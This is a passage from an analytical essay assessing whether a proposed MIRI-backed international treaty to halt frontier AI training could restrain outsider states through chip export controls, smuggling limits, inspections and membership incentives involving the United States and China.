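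Better training methods could also help outsiders overcome a shortage of chips. A country with 1,000 H100s could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days at 40% of top speed. To match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, it would need methods about 290 times as efficient. At the past rate of improvement, that would take a little over five years, or about three with 10,000 chips. Another advance as large as the transformer would shorten the five years to a little over three. The MIRI team concedes that algorithms could eventually erase the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

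This looks right if the research bans work. Past progress came from many laboratories that shared much of their research and had plenty of chips for experiments, so a small country working alone would probably be slower. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Chip controls alone would more plausibly give the coalition several years, after which it would need wider membership, stricter limits on research, or some way to make the technology safe.

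Chinese chipmaking would matter most if China stayed out of the treaty. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Export controls could therefore slow China down considerably, but they would not remove the chips it already has. A tenth of the world's capacity in Stanford's count is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which could in theory finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 17 days.

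Smugglers also get chips past the American controls aimed at China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If China joined the treaty, the largest known buyer of smuggled chips would be a member, but smaller buyers would remain. A cluster of 1,000 chips is far easier to smuggle than the hundreds of thousands that have probably reached China.

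China's reasons to stay in the treaty could also weaken after it joined. Access to the members' chip supply is a strong reason to stay while China depends on foreign chips, but it would lose less by leaving as its own industry improves. The United States already has less to lose from being cut off, since most AI chip designers are American, although it too relies on TSMC's factories. The clause can require both states to join before the treaty takes effect, but their reasons to stay may weaken at different speeds.

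The two states could also weaken the treaty from inside. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice only if the executive council agrees by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The agreement partly compensates by letting both countries run their own verification, using satellites and other intelligence. Smaller members gather less intelligence, so they would have to trust what the two powers told them. Deciding on inspections by majority vote, as in the book's draft, would suit smaller members better, but the United States and China might then refuse to ratify.

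Early members would face burdens that later ones could avoid. They would have to monitor many outsiders with few partners to share the expense, while companies outside the treaty undercut their own. A few researchers who moved abroad could take scarce knowledge with them. The MIRI team recognises these problems and expects small countries to hesitate. It wants the United States, China and other large economies to join first and pay for most of the early monitoring, and it would use import bans to protect members' companies. Requiring the United States and China to join from the start helps because no small country would have to accept the cap before they did.

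A coalition that includes the United States and China has a reasonable chance of restraining a small country for several years, as long as the members keep enforcing their controls. If either power stayed out, it would have a large stock of chips, nuclear weapons and the ability to retaliate, and MIRI's methods would probably not be enough to restrain it.
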